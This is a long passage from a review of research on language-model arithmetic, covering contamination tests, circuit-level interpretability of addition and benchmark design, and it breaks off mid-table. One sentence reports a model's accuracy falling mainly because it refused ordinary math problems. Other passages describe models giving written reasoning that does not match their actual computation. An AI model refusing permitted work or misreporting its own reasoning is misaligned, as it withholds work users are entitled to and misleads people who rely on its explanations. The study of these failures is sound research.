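Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 25.82 points for Gemma 4, 19.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.16 for GPT-OSS. They measure each drop from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every original problem in the set. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had not solved them all, so their drops include problems they might have failed even in their original form.

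We can use the original scores to estimate the real drops. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original GSM8K problems, so it must have solved between 80% and 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 renumbered problems are typical of those 1,885, Gemma 4 lost between 6 and 12 points. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 to 7 points.

Even the figure for GPT-OSS is probably too high, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time, even with the same numbers. GPT-OSS scored 94.25% on the full set, and the problems it solved once should, on average, be at least as easy for it. Random failures can therefore explain up to about 6 of the 12 points, again assuming the 732 problems are typical, and something else has to explain the other 6.

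One possible explanation is familiarity with the original problems. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 problems, so at least 681 of the 2,000 come from its training set, which developers use openly. Natalia's problem is one of these. Another possible explanation is faulty questions. One renumbered problem, offered as a valid example, is printed with "$3 place settings" where the calculation needs three settings. This could be a typesetting error or a mistake that the checks missed.

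The low original scores also suggest a problem with the settings or the grading. In another 2026 test, the older Gemma 3 27B scored 95.0% on GSM8K, far above the 81.35% that Barker and colleagues report for Gemma 4. They acknowledge that cut-off or badly formatted replies could count as wrong answers. They also don't report how many wrong answers matched the original answers, which would be the best evidence of recall.

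### Counting repeats of the old answer

An experiment from January 2026 did count them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in eleven languages, to test three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. They kept the problems that a model could solve within ten attempts without writing any reasoning, since those answers were the most likely to come from memory. They then changed a single number in each problem. The table gives the share of the English problems for which a model still produced the old answer:

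| Model | Without written reasoning (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31 | 25 |
| 14B | 27 | 16 |
| 32B | 32 | 20 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recalculated. The models probably relied on recall much less often than these figures imply. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so some of the "old" answers were right. The figures are also pass@10 results, which count a problem if any of ten attempts gives the old answer. If the chance of giving the old answer were the same for every problem, a rate of 3.6% per attempt would produce the 31%.

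Some matches could also be lucky guesses, because changing one number often changes the answer only slightly. A tester could estimate how many by asking the original question and counting how often the model gives the edited problem's answer. Written reasoning lowered the rate in every English comparison, so whether the model writes out its reasoning matters as much here as in tests with bare sums.

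### Inverted problems

An inverted problem takes a number from the original question and makes it the new answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, published an automatic way to do this in May 2026. A program hides one number, states the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural question, then checks that it has only one answer and doesn't give that answer away. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models, with ten attempts at each problem. These are some of the average scores:

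| Model | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, inverted (%) | AIME 2025, original (%) | AIME 2025, inverted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 | 96.5 | 41.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4 | 95.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.0 | 96.1 | 16.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.5 | 81.8 | 1.1 | 23.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.4 | 42.9 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1 | 41.4 | 0.4 | 11.1 |

Inversion can make a problem easier or harder, so neither a gain nor a loss in score measures memory by itself. The large gains on AIME 2025 probably arise because the hidden number is often a small whole number that a model can find by trial, while an original AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. On GSM8K, working backwards may be harder for weaker models.

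Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the original answer to the inverted question. This happened in 2.9% of cases on MATH-500 (2021), 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa (2026). They cautiously suggest that models have memorised more answers from older sets. But the inverted question contains the original answer, so a model can copy it without having memorised it.

On GSM8K, models repeated the old answer in 1.4% of cases when Gemini had rewritten the question, but in 5.7% when the program had only added a second question to the original text. The models' memory of the source problems was the same in both conditions, so the extra repeats more likely came from models answering the original question, which was still there.

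One reply looks more like recall. The model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and gave 100 − |−1| = 20. That calculation actually gives 99, and 20 was the old answer. The model seems to have fitted the calculation to 20, although that number could have come from the question rather than from memory.

### Rewording, renumbering and translating the same problems

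In September 2026, Li and colleagues applied several changes to 100 competition problems: 30 from AIME 2025, 30 from AIME 2026 and 40 from the easier AMC 2023. Each problem appeared in its original wording, three paraphrases, three renumbered versions and five other languages. The renumbered versions rearranged the original constants and preserved their digits, which avoids the usual problem of renumbering making the numbers larger. Models made 48 attempts at each original and 16 at each variant.

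Paraphrasing a problem interferes with recall of its exact wording, but a model that recognises the problem can still give a memorised answer. Changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong. Translation also tests how well the model knows the language. The released version of Qwen3-8B got 69.3% right in English, 70.1% in Spanish and 43.2% in Swahili, and the low Swahili score surely reflects its command of Swahili more than its mathematical ability.

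The table shows how consistently models solved the three paraphrases. A model counts as solving a paraphrase if at least one of its 16 attempts is correct.

| Model | Solved at least one paraphrase (%) | Solved all three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before further training | 53 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B as released | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B before further training | 55 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B as released | 90 | 87 |
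| DeepSeek-Math-7B as released | 45 | 20 |

Li and colleagues found the same improvement in the Qwen3 models on the renumbered problems. Those problems have new answers, so recalling the old ones can't explain the improvement. But the paper's accuracy tables combine renumbered problems with paraphrases, so we can't tell from them how many points the models lost because of the new numbers alone.

### Whether the drops shrink in stronger models

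In most of these tests, stronger models lose less accuracy. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap on GSM1k. On inverted GSM8K problems, the models in the table that scored 95% or more on the originals lost less than one point, while the two weakest lost more than ten. GPT-OSS did best on Barker and colleagues' renumbered problems. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on altered GSM8K problems in Bangla and also found that the larger ones coped better.

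A model whose score drops only slightly on new problems may still have seen the test. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models have seen GSM8K but can solve new problems of the same kind anyway. They point out that it would be odd if Mistral had protected only its largest model from contamination. On this view, contamination adds most to the scores of models that couldn't have solved the problems themselves, and little to the score of a model that can solve 96% of new problems.

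*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent commercial models in these comparisons, which date from early 2026. It altered the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo most of the changes. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer.

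Golikov and colleagues kept the original numbers because a failure on changed numbers could come from either the reasoning or the arithmetic. Their test is therefore a good check on whether a model depends on familiar wording, but a model could still decode a problem, recognise it and recall the answer. Ni's word problems derived from GSM8K come closer to testing models on new questions. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them, but Gemini 3 on minimal thinking failed most, so a strong model can still do badly under some settings.

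## Looking inside the model for the procedure it uses

In all the tests so far, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also examine what happens between the question and the answer. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. For a given prompt, each neuron has an activation, a number that later layers take as input. The neurons a model relies on for a task form a circuit. If researchers can find the circuit for addition, they can compare it with the school method, a table of answers or a set of heuristics.

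### Three ways of linking units to an answer

The simplest method is to train a probe, a small statistical model that reads a value from the activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at each layer of Llama3-8B to predict the result of an arithmetic problem. The probes predicted it reliably only at the equals sign, the last token of the prompt, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. This suggests that the model works out the result in the second half of its layers.

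Activation patching goes further by changing what the model does. Researchers run the model on two problems, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, and save the activations from the second. They then rerun the first problem, overwriting a chosen group of units with the saved values. If the answer becomes 573, those units control the last digit, since the 3 comes from the second problem and the 57 from the first. If the answer stays the same, either the model doesn't depend on those units or other units make up for them.

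Patching units one at a time takes a separate run for each, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has more than 440,000. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (saved activation − current activation) × slope

The slope is how fast the model's preference for one answer over another rises with the unit's activation. If the saved activation is 2.0, the current one is 1.5 and the slope is 0.04, the estimated effect is (2.0 − 1.5) × 0.04 = 0.02. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which may not hold for large changes, so researchers should check some of the estimates by actually replacing the activations.

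### A readable value may go unused

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out a value, but the model may never use that information. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers is larger when one of them is in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also trained probes to read the comparison from the models' activations. These are the percentages of correct comparisons, where guessing would give 50%:

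| Model | Model's own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 57.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's reasoning | 64.2 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 |

Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, regardless of which was larger. Their activations contained the information needed to answer correctly, but it had almost no influence on their replies.

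Part of the gap arises because the probes learned from many examples of the task, while each model saw only one in its prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% without this fine-tuning, though outsiders can't probe it.

A probe can also do part of the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues could read the size of single numbers from Mistral 7B with a typical error of 2.3% in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. If the activations contain the sizes of both numbers, a probe can subtract one from the other, even if the model has never compared them. But in four of the seven models, the comparison probe told close numbers apart much better than comparing two separate size readings did. This suggests that those models had done some comparing. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't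 test how the models use what the probes found.

### Heuristics and rotations in short sums

Nikankin and colleagues mainly used patching and switched units off to find out what the model uses for arithmetic. They studied the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, with answers that fit in one token, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In Llama3-8B, three attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign. Units in the later layers then each raise the scores of certain candidate answers. For each operation, 200 units per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

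The researchers compared these units with a list of simple rules, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", "the first number is even" or "the two numbers are equal". They matched 91% of the units to at least one rule. Their criterion was fairly loose, because the problems that activated a unit most had to overlap only 60% with those the rule covers, and the list included many ranges and remainders.

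Switching units off gives better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled every unit that matched a given rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

The problems that Llama3-8B failed had more matching units on average than those it solved, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the wrong answers. But these units gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Unlike a forgotten carry in the school method, such a mistake doesn't come from a single faulty step.

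Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, the activations for a number a are close to a weighted mix of nine values: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. We can picture a as a position on a line, and each cosine and sine pair as a position on a dial that completes a turn every T steps. The line and the four dials together form a helix.

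To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Steps per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

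The smaller dials help because one step on the largest dial is only 3.6°, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. One step on the ten-step dial is 36°, which makes the last digit much easier to get right. The line is needed to distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same position on every dial.

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched GPT-J's activations to test whether the model uses this helical structure. They changed the first number in a problem, then replaced the activations for the new number with values calculated from the helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the genuine activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

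They also found a helix for the sum at the equals sign and showed that later layers use it. They could not isolate the step that turns the two operands' helices into this one, and without that step the account does not describe a procedure for adding. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but this remains a hypothesis. The evidence is most detailed for GPT-J, which solved 80.5% of these short sums. Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0% but depended less on the sum's helix.

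The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to results ending in 5 is active once every ten numbers, or once per turn of the ten-step dial, so a researcher could describe it as a heuristic or as part of a rotation. The accounts differ on whether the units carry out one coordinated operation or make separate contributions that add up.

### Anthropic's trace of 36 + 59

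The same sum appears in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Anthropic's researchers found two paths that work in parallel. One approximates the answer, and the other determines its last digit exactly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the longer paper behind this account, describes a "lookup table" on the second path. One entry in the table responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

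This method gets the carry right without an explicit carrying step as long as the estimate is within about 5 of the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. That allows an error of about 5% for 36 + 59, but only about 0.06% for 4827 + 3196. Two such paths could therefore work reliably on short sums but fail on long ones, unless the model also has a way to determine the digits in between.

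When Anthropic asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. A tester shouldn't treat a model's description of its method as evidence of the method it used.

Anthropic says that its tracing technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the trace shows may be an artefact of the tools.

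### Separate digits and the missing carry

The last-digit path suggests that a model may treat the columns of a sum separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for a separate circuit for each digit position in sums and differences of three-digit numbers. Its main models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, read and write a three-digit number as one token, so the tokenizer would not explain why they handled digits separately, if they did.

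The change from 578 to 573 comes from this study. The researchers replaced only the units they had linked to the last digit, and the model combined the last digit of one answer with the first two digits of the other. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units for a single digit produced exactly the intended combination in 51% of additions for the last digit, 33% for the middle digit and 68.5% for the first. In the 70B model, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Probability mostly shifted to the intended digit, so the separation between digits is real but far from complete.

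These circuits are also very large, together containing about 60% of the units in each of the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The difference is probably partly due to the selection method. Baeumel and colleagues first chose units whose activations vary with the digits in a column, and many such units may not affect the answer.

They suggest that heuristics may be parts of these digit circuits. In Llama 3 8B, a unit that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the first-digit circuit, and a unit that responds to even results belonged to the last-digit circuit. The comparison was small and relied on inspecting individual units, but it offers a plausible way to reconcile the two accounts.

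All the main experiments left out sums with carries. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the last-digit units for 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where adding the last digits produces a carry. The model mostly favoured 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, over 582. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model handles carries elsewhere. But separate digit circuits cannot add most numbers without a way to carry, so the study does not explain the part of the procedure that matters most for long sums.

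### A sum on which one-digit lookahead fails

The earlier study of carries, *The Lookahead Limitation*, offers a possible answer for the part that this one leaves out. As described above, Baeumel and colleagues propose there that models predict a carry by looking only one column to the right. Their example of a failure is 147 + 255 = 402. If the model guesses wrongly that the tens don't carry, the steps are:

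| Digit to write | Sum of its column | Next column to the right | Predicted carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Unclear, guessed as 0 | 3 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | None | 0 | 2 |

The model outputs 302. The last two digits are right and the first is off by one, the same kind of borderline-carry error that Bie and colleagues found in deployed models.

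Probes supported the idea of a short lookahead. When Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, a probe identified the last digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the middle digit notably more often.

The researchers also measured how often the models wrote the right first digit, using 100 sums of each kind:

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-7B (%) |
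|---|---|---|---|
| No column carries, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens sum to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 |
| Tens sum to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 |

One-digit lookahead predicts where the errors occur, but the models make fewer errors than they would if they ignored the units column. A model that ignored that column might prefer one guess to the other, but it would lose as much accuracy on sums without a carry from the units as it gained on sums with one. Its scores in the last two rows would therefore add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must use some information about the units column that one-digit lookahead leaves out.

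Sums of more than two numbers are a harder test. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and the shortcut can't determine it whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. For random digits, this happens three times in ten, compared with one in ten for two numbers. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as much as would be expected if they used the shortcut.

### Sums in number words

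The studies above use sums written in digits, so they don't show whether a model uses the same circuit when the notation changes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) examines this question using 2,000 problems and 13 base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half need a carry.

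Every problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, with one worked example in the same format. All 13 models did best in digits:

| Format | Example | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4 | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9 | 0.078 |
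| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8 | 0.069 |

These models clearly lack notation invariance, even for number words that are common in English text. Part of the drop may come from reading or writing the numbers, as it may for the numeral scripts that Reddy and colleagues tested.

#### How the researchers measured overlap

For each problem, de Varda and colleagues reversed the signs, so that 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both versions, right or wrong, and used attribution patching to estimate how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other. The models seldom produce correct answers in Italian, so using the correct answers instead would have identified units that could lead to the right answer rather than the units behind the answer the model gave.

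The 1% of units with the highest average scores form the circuit for that format. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the units in the English circuit are also in the digit circuit, compared with about a seventh for Spanish and an eighth for Italian. Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their units, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance.

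Reversing the signs narrows what the measure can detect. If a unit represents 44 the same way in both versions, its activation doesn't change, so its estimated effect is zero. The circuit therefore contains units that help distinguish adding from subtracting, but may leave out many of the units that process the numbers.

#### What overlap predicts

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, and the Italian figure could be due to chance. With only 13 models, all three correlations are imprecise. A better model might also have higher accuracy and more overlap without one causing the other.

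Comparing individual problems avoids this difficulty because it stays within a single model. For each word problem, De Varda and colleagues added up the estimated effects of the digit circuit's units, a total they call the loading. Models were more often correct on problems with a higher loading. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

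Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low and rose when it was high, though the outcome was then still uncertain. Failure is therefore easier to predict when the model doesn't use the digit circuit than success is when it does. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. A model that uses it can still misread a number word, miss a carry or write the wrong word in its answer, while a model that doesn't use it may have no other way to get the answer.

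The base rate explains part of this asymmetry. In Italian, always predicting that the median model would fail would be right 93% of the time. In English, the median model solved more than a third of the problems, so accuracy near zero at low loading is more informative.

To check the estimates, the researchers made the actual replacements in all 13 models. They ran the version with reversed signs, overwrote the digit circuit's units with their values from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference moved further on problems the model solved than on those it got wrong, and 32 of these results were significant. The effect of replacing random sets of units correlated much more weakly with accuracy. This confirms that the circuit affects the answer, but shows only a correlation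 between its influence and correctness.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token was a better warning of failure than the loading. It explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for the loading. The loading did at least as well as probes that the researchers had trained on 2,000 problems written in digits, and calculating it required no correct answers.

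When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit for any one format also predicted correctness in all the others, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. This fits the idea of a shared arithmetic circuit that each format engages to a different degree. But the researchers stress that they can't tell what the shared units compute. A model could use the same circuit for 44 + 22 and "forty-four plus twenty-two" even if that circuit contained only heuristics for short sums.

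### Whether heuristics count as computation

There are 90,601 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 300. Nikankin and colleagues traced most of Llama3-8B's addition in this range to about 3,200 units in its later layers, or one for every 28 sums. That is too few units to store each sum separately, and the same heuristic helps with many different sums. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and an algorithm.

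There is a good case for calling this computation, because the result depends systematically on the operands and the method would work for pairs that never appeared in the training text. No single unit adds, but the same is true of the logic gates in a pocket calculator. The school method also relies on memorised digit sums, and if Baeumel and colleagues are right about the digit circuits, some of the model's heuristics may correspond to parts of that method.

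The case against is that the calculator's parts and the school method extend to longer numbers. To add one more column, we repeat the same step and pass on the carry. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to 4827 + 3196, and more such units would extend the range only a little. On this view, complete accuracy up to 300 reflects only how many rules the model has learned. The model's procedure is similar to Kripke's "quus", which matches addition for all the numbers that someone has tried so far.

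The second answer fits the term "rule-based computation", because heuristics limited to short sums don't extend to longer operands, however accurate they are. But these heuristics could supply the steps of a procedure that works at any length. Column addition requires only 200 different steps, two for each of the 100 pairs of digits, one with an incoming carry and one without. A model whose heuristics get all 200 right could add numbers of any length if it also kept track of the columns and carries.

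### From a single pass to written reasoning

Written reasoning lets a model keep track of carries. The circuits in this section belong to models that answer straight after the equals sign, so they show little about a model that writes out its working first. If such a model starts from the units digit and works upwards, it doesn't need to look ahead, and a weakness like the one on 147 + 255 need not affect its answer.

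Researchers have found it much harder to trace reasoning that a model writes out in steps. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, while a model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words. Researchers would also have to follow how each written step affects the ones after it.

A model's written steps are not a reliable record of its computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found that Claude internally computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude's output sometimes described a calculation as done, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead to that answer. Researchers could apply the idea of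 patching to the text of a long sum by changing a written carry and checking whether the next digit also changes.

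## Designing a test and deciding what a failure shows

Many of the low scores in earlier tests have several possible causes, because the testers changed more than one thing at once or left out a control. A tester can rule out most of these causes by planning ahead, in eight steps:

1. State the claim, with the numbers and notations it covers.
2. Fix the answer mode.
3. Generate fresh operands with a program.
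4. Change one property of the sums at a time.
5. Add controls for whatever else the change affects.
6. Choose a sample large enough to detect the difference that matters.
7. Classify the wrong answers.
8. Report the settings, and count the replies that gave no usable answer.

### What final answers can support

Final answers can establish that a model gets 98% of five-digit sums right, but showing that it adds by a rule takes evidence about the steps in between. Nwadike and colleagues, in their May 2026 guide, sort the evidence by strength. Final answers alone show how well a model performs a task. Written steps add little if nobody tests them, because a model can write steps that have no bearing on its answer. Steps that a program has checked are better evidence, especially if changing a step also changes the answer as it should.

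The guide measures checked steps by the average share of valid steps and by the share of solutions in which every step is valid. The second measure is stricter because one invalid step fails the whole solution.

One reply is that users need reliable answers on the inputs they have. A model that adds prices for a shop works in ordinary digits and never has to add in letters. The shop needs to know how often the model gets those sums wrong, say one in 500, and a sharp drop in accuracy on invented symbols is irrelevant. Nwadike and colleagues accept final-answer scores as evidence of this kind of performance and object only to treating them as strong evidence of reasoning.

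A test predicts the errors users will see as long as its sums resemble theirs, which is easy to get wrong. A model that guesses whether to carry when the next column to the right sums to 9 does well on random numbers. But prices such as 24.99 and 13.00 often produce such columns, so a shop using the model could see far more errors than the test predicted.

No finite set of correct sums can prove that a model follows a rule for all numbers, as the "quus" example showed, so the claim should specify the range of numbers it covers. Barman and colleagues also warn that tests meant to go beyond the training data may stay close to it, in which case a good score shows only that the model can handle small changes.

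### Choosing the answer mode

Asking for only the answer is a good way to test what a model can do without writing out steps. The replies are easy to grade, and testers can compare the results with studies of the model's internal circuits. But it is a poor way to test unfamiliar notation, because the model has nowhere to write the translated numbers. Testers also have to switch off any hidden thinking, or at least report how many thinking tokens the model used.

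Written reasoning suits a claim about following a procedure, and it shows testers where a sum went wrong. It usually raises accuracy, but not always. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested Olmo 3 7B on sums of two, four and six digits after each of three stages of training. The table adds the scores of Li and colleagues for formulas in ordinary and rarer forms:

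| Model | Problems | Answer alone (%) | Written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | Addition | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | Addition | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | Addition | 86.9 | 93.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Ordinary formulas | 33.3 | 89.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Rarer formulas | 11.3 | 39.3 |

Only the last of the three Olmo 3 differences is statistically significant. All three exclude problems where either reply did not finish within 2,048 tokens. For the final model, this removed 93 of 384 problems, including about half of those with six digits. If all 93 counted as failures of written reasoning, the model's score would be 71% instead of 93.1%.

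The exclusions also leave an easier set of problems. When giving only the answer, the supervised model scored 79.1% on the 383 problems it finished, but 86.6% on the 290 that the final model also finished. The final model scored 86.9% on the same 290, so the later training hardly changed accuracy without written steps. The training may have helped when the model wrote out its steps, but the supervised model also gained from writing them out, and the difference between the two models' gains could be due to chance.

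Dalton also gave each version of the model the reasoning written by the others. All three versions did about equally well when given reasoning from the same source, and all did best with reasoning from the final version. This suggests that the final version writes more useful steps, not that it uses them better.

In another experiment, Dalton hid parts of the written working from the model as it continued a sum. Hiding the line that applied a carry changed the digit in that column only slightly more often than hiding a random line. Also hiding the previous line, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final version significantly more than hiding a random pair of lines. A tester who changes a written carry to see whether the answer changes to match should therefore change every mention of that carry.

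OLMo 2's score fell by 50.5 points on rarer forms with written reasoning and by 22 points without it. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model rely more on memorised patterns. However, the model lost 56% of its correct answers with reasoning and 66% without, so the proportional drop was larger without reasoning. Testers should report all four scores, because a difference in points means little when the starting scores are so far apart.

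#### How much reasoning to allow

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve scores on basic math. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting and finding a median. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per reply, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, scored 72.2% with about 6,070 tokens. The two followed instructions about equally often, so badly formatted answers probably explain little of the gap. But the smaller Phi-4-mini improved from 54.6% to 70.2% with the same kind of training. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models gained nothing from higher reasoning effort.

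Some models may do best with written reasoning of medium length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) tested prompts that ranged from encouraging a model to skip steps to asking for every step, and found that Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 at an intermediate length. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) found that written reasoning helped more with repeated modular addition when every step added the same number than when the numbers differed. A tester making a general claim about written reasoning should therefore try at least two effort settings and more than one kind of sum.

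#### When to allow code

Testers should let the model use code when the claim is about an assistant that will have code available. They should log when the model skips the tool or miscopies its result, the two kinds of error that Bie and colleagues found in this mode. Testers can also check whether the model has understood a new notation by running its program on thousands of other sums in that notation.

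### Generating sums and changing one property

A program can produce new operands for every test and record its seed, the number that lets others reproduce the same problems. Srivastava and colleagues generated 42,000 problems per open model this way. Nwadike and colleagues recommend publishing the generator but holding back some seeds, so that later models cannot train on the test.

Newly generated sums may already be in the model's training data. Dalton searched 2.6 million records from Olmo 3's later training stages for the 98 different sums at each length. The records contained 76 of the two-digit sums, one four-digit sum (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums, so two-digit sums are a poor choice for ruling out recall. The search didn't cover the much larger text from the first stage of training, so the true overlap may be higher.

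Sums built to contain particular carries can be too uniform. In Dalton's test, sums in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest, with accuracy between 96.8% and 100%, probably because many followed a simple pattern such as 9999 + 1. The hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, had digits that suggested carries but formed no long chain. At each length, 64 of the 128 sums were random and 64 were constructed. The six-digit set contained 30 duplicates, which must have come mostly from the constructed sums because random six-digit sums almost never repeat.

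*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) gives a good example of changing one property at a time. It used small networks trained on two-digit sums with leading zeros:

| Test sum | What is new |
|---|---|
| 49 + 07 = 056 | Nothing, the format matches training |
| 049 + 007 = 0056 | A longer layout with the same values |
| 241 + 320 = 0561 | Larger numbers, with no carry into the hundreds |
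| 289 + 173 = 0462 | A carry into the hundreds |
| 782 + 289 = 1071 | A carry into the thousands |

If a network fails on 049 + 007, the layout alone can make it fail, so its errors on larger numbers don't show that it can't add them. A test that used only the first and last rows wouldn't reveal this.

Testers can build a similar series for notation. They can start with ordinary digits, then put spaces between the digits, then replace the digits with letters but accept an answer in digits, and finally require the answer in letters too. Every version should use the same sums.

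### Controls

The controls measure the parts of the task that a change of notation affects apart from adding. These examples use Yan and colleagues' letters, in which hray is 4827 and ruai is 8023:

| Control | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
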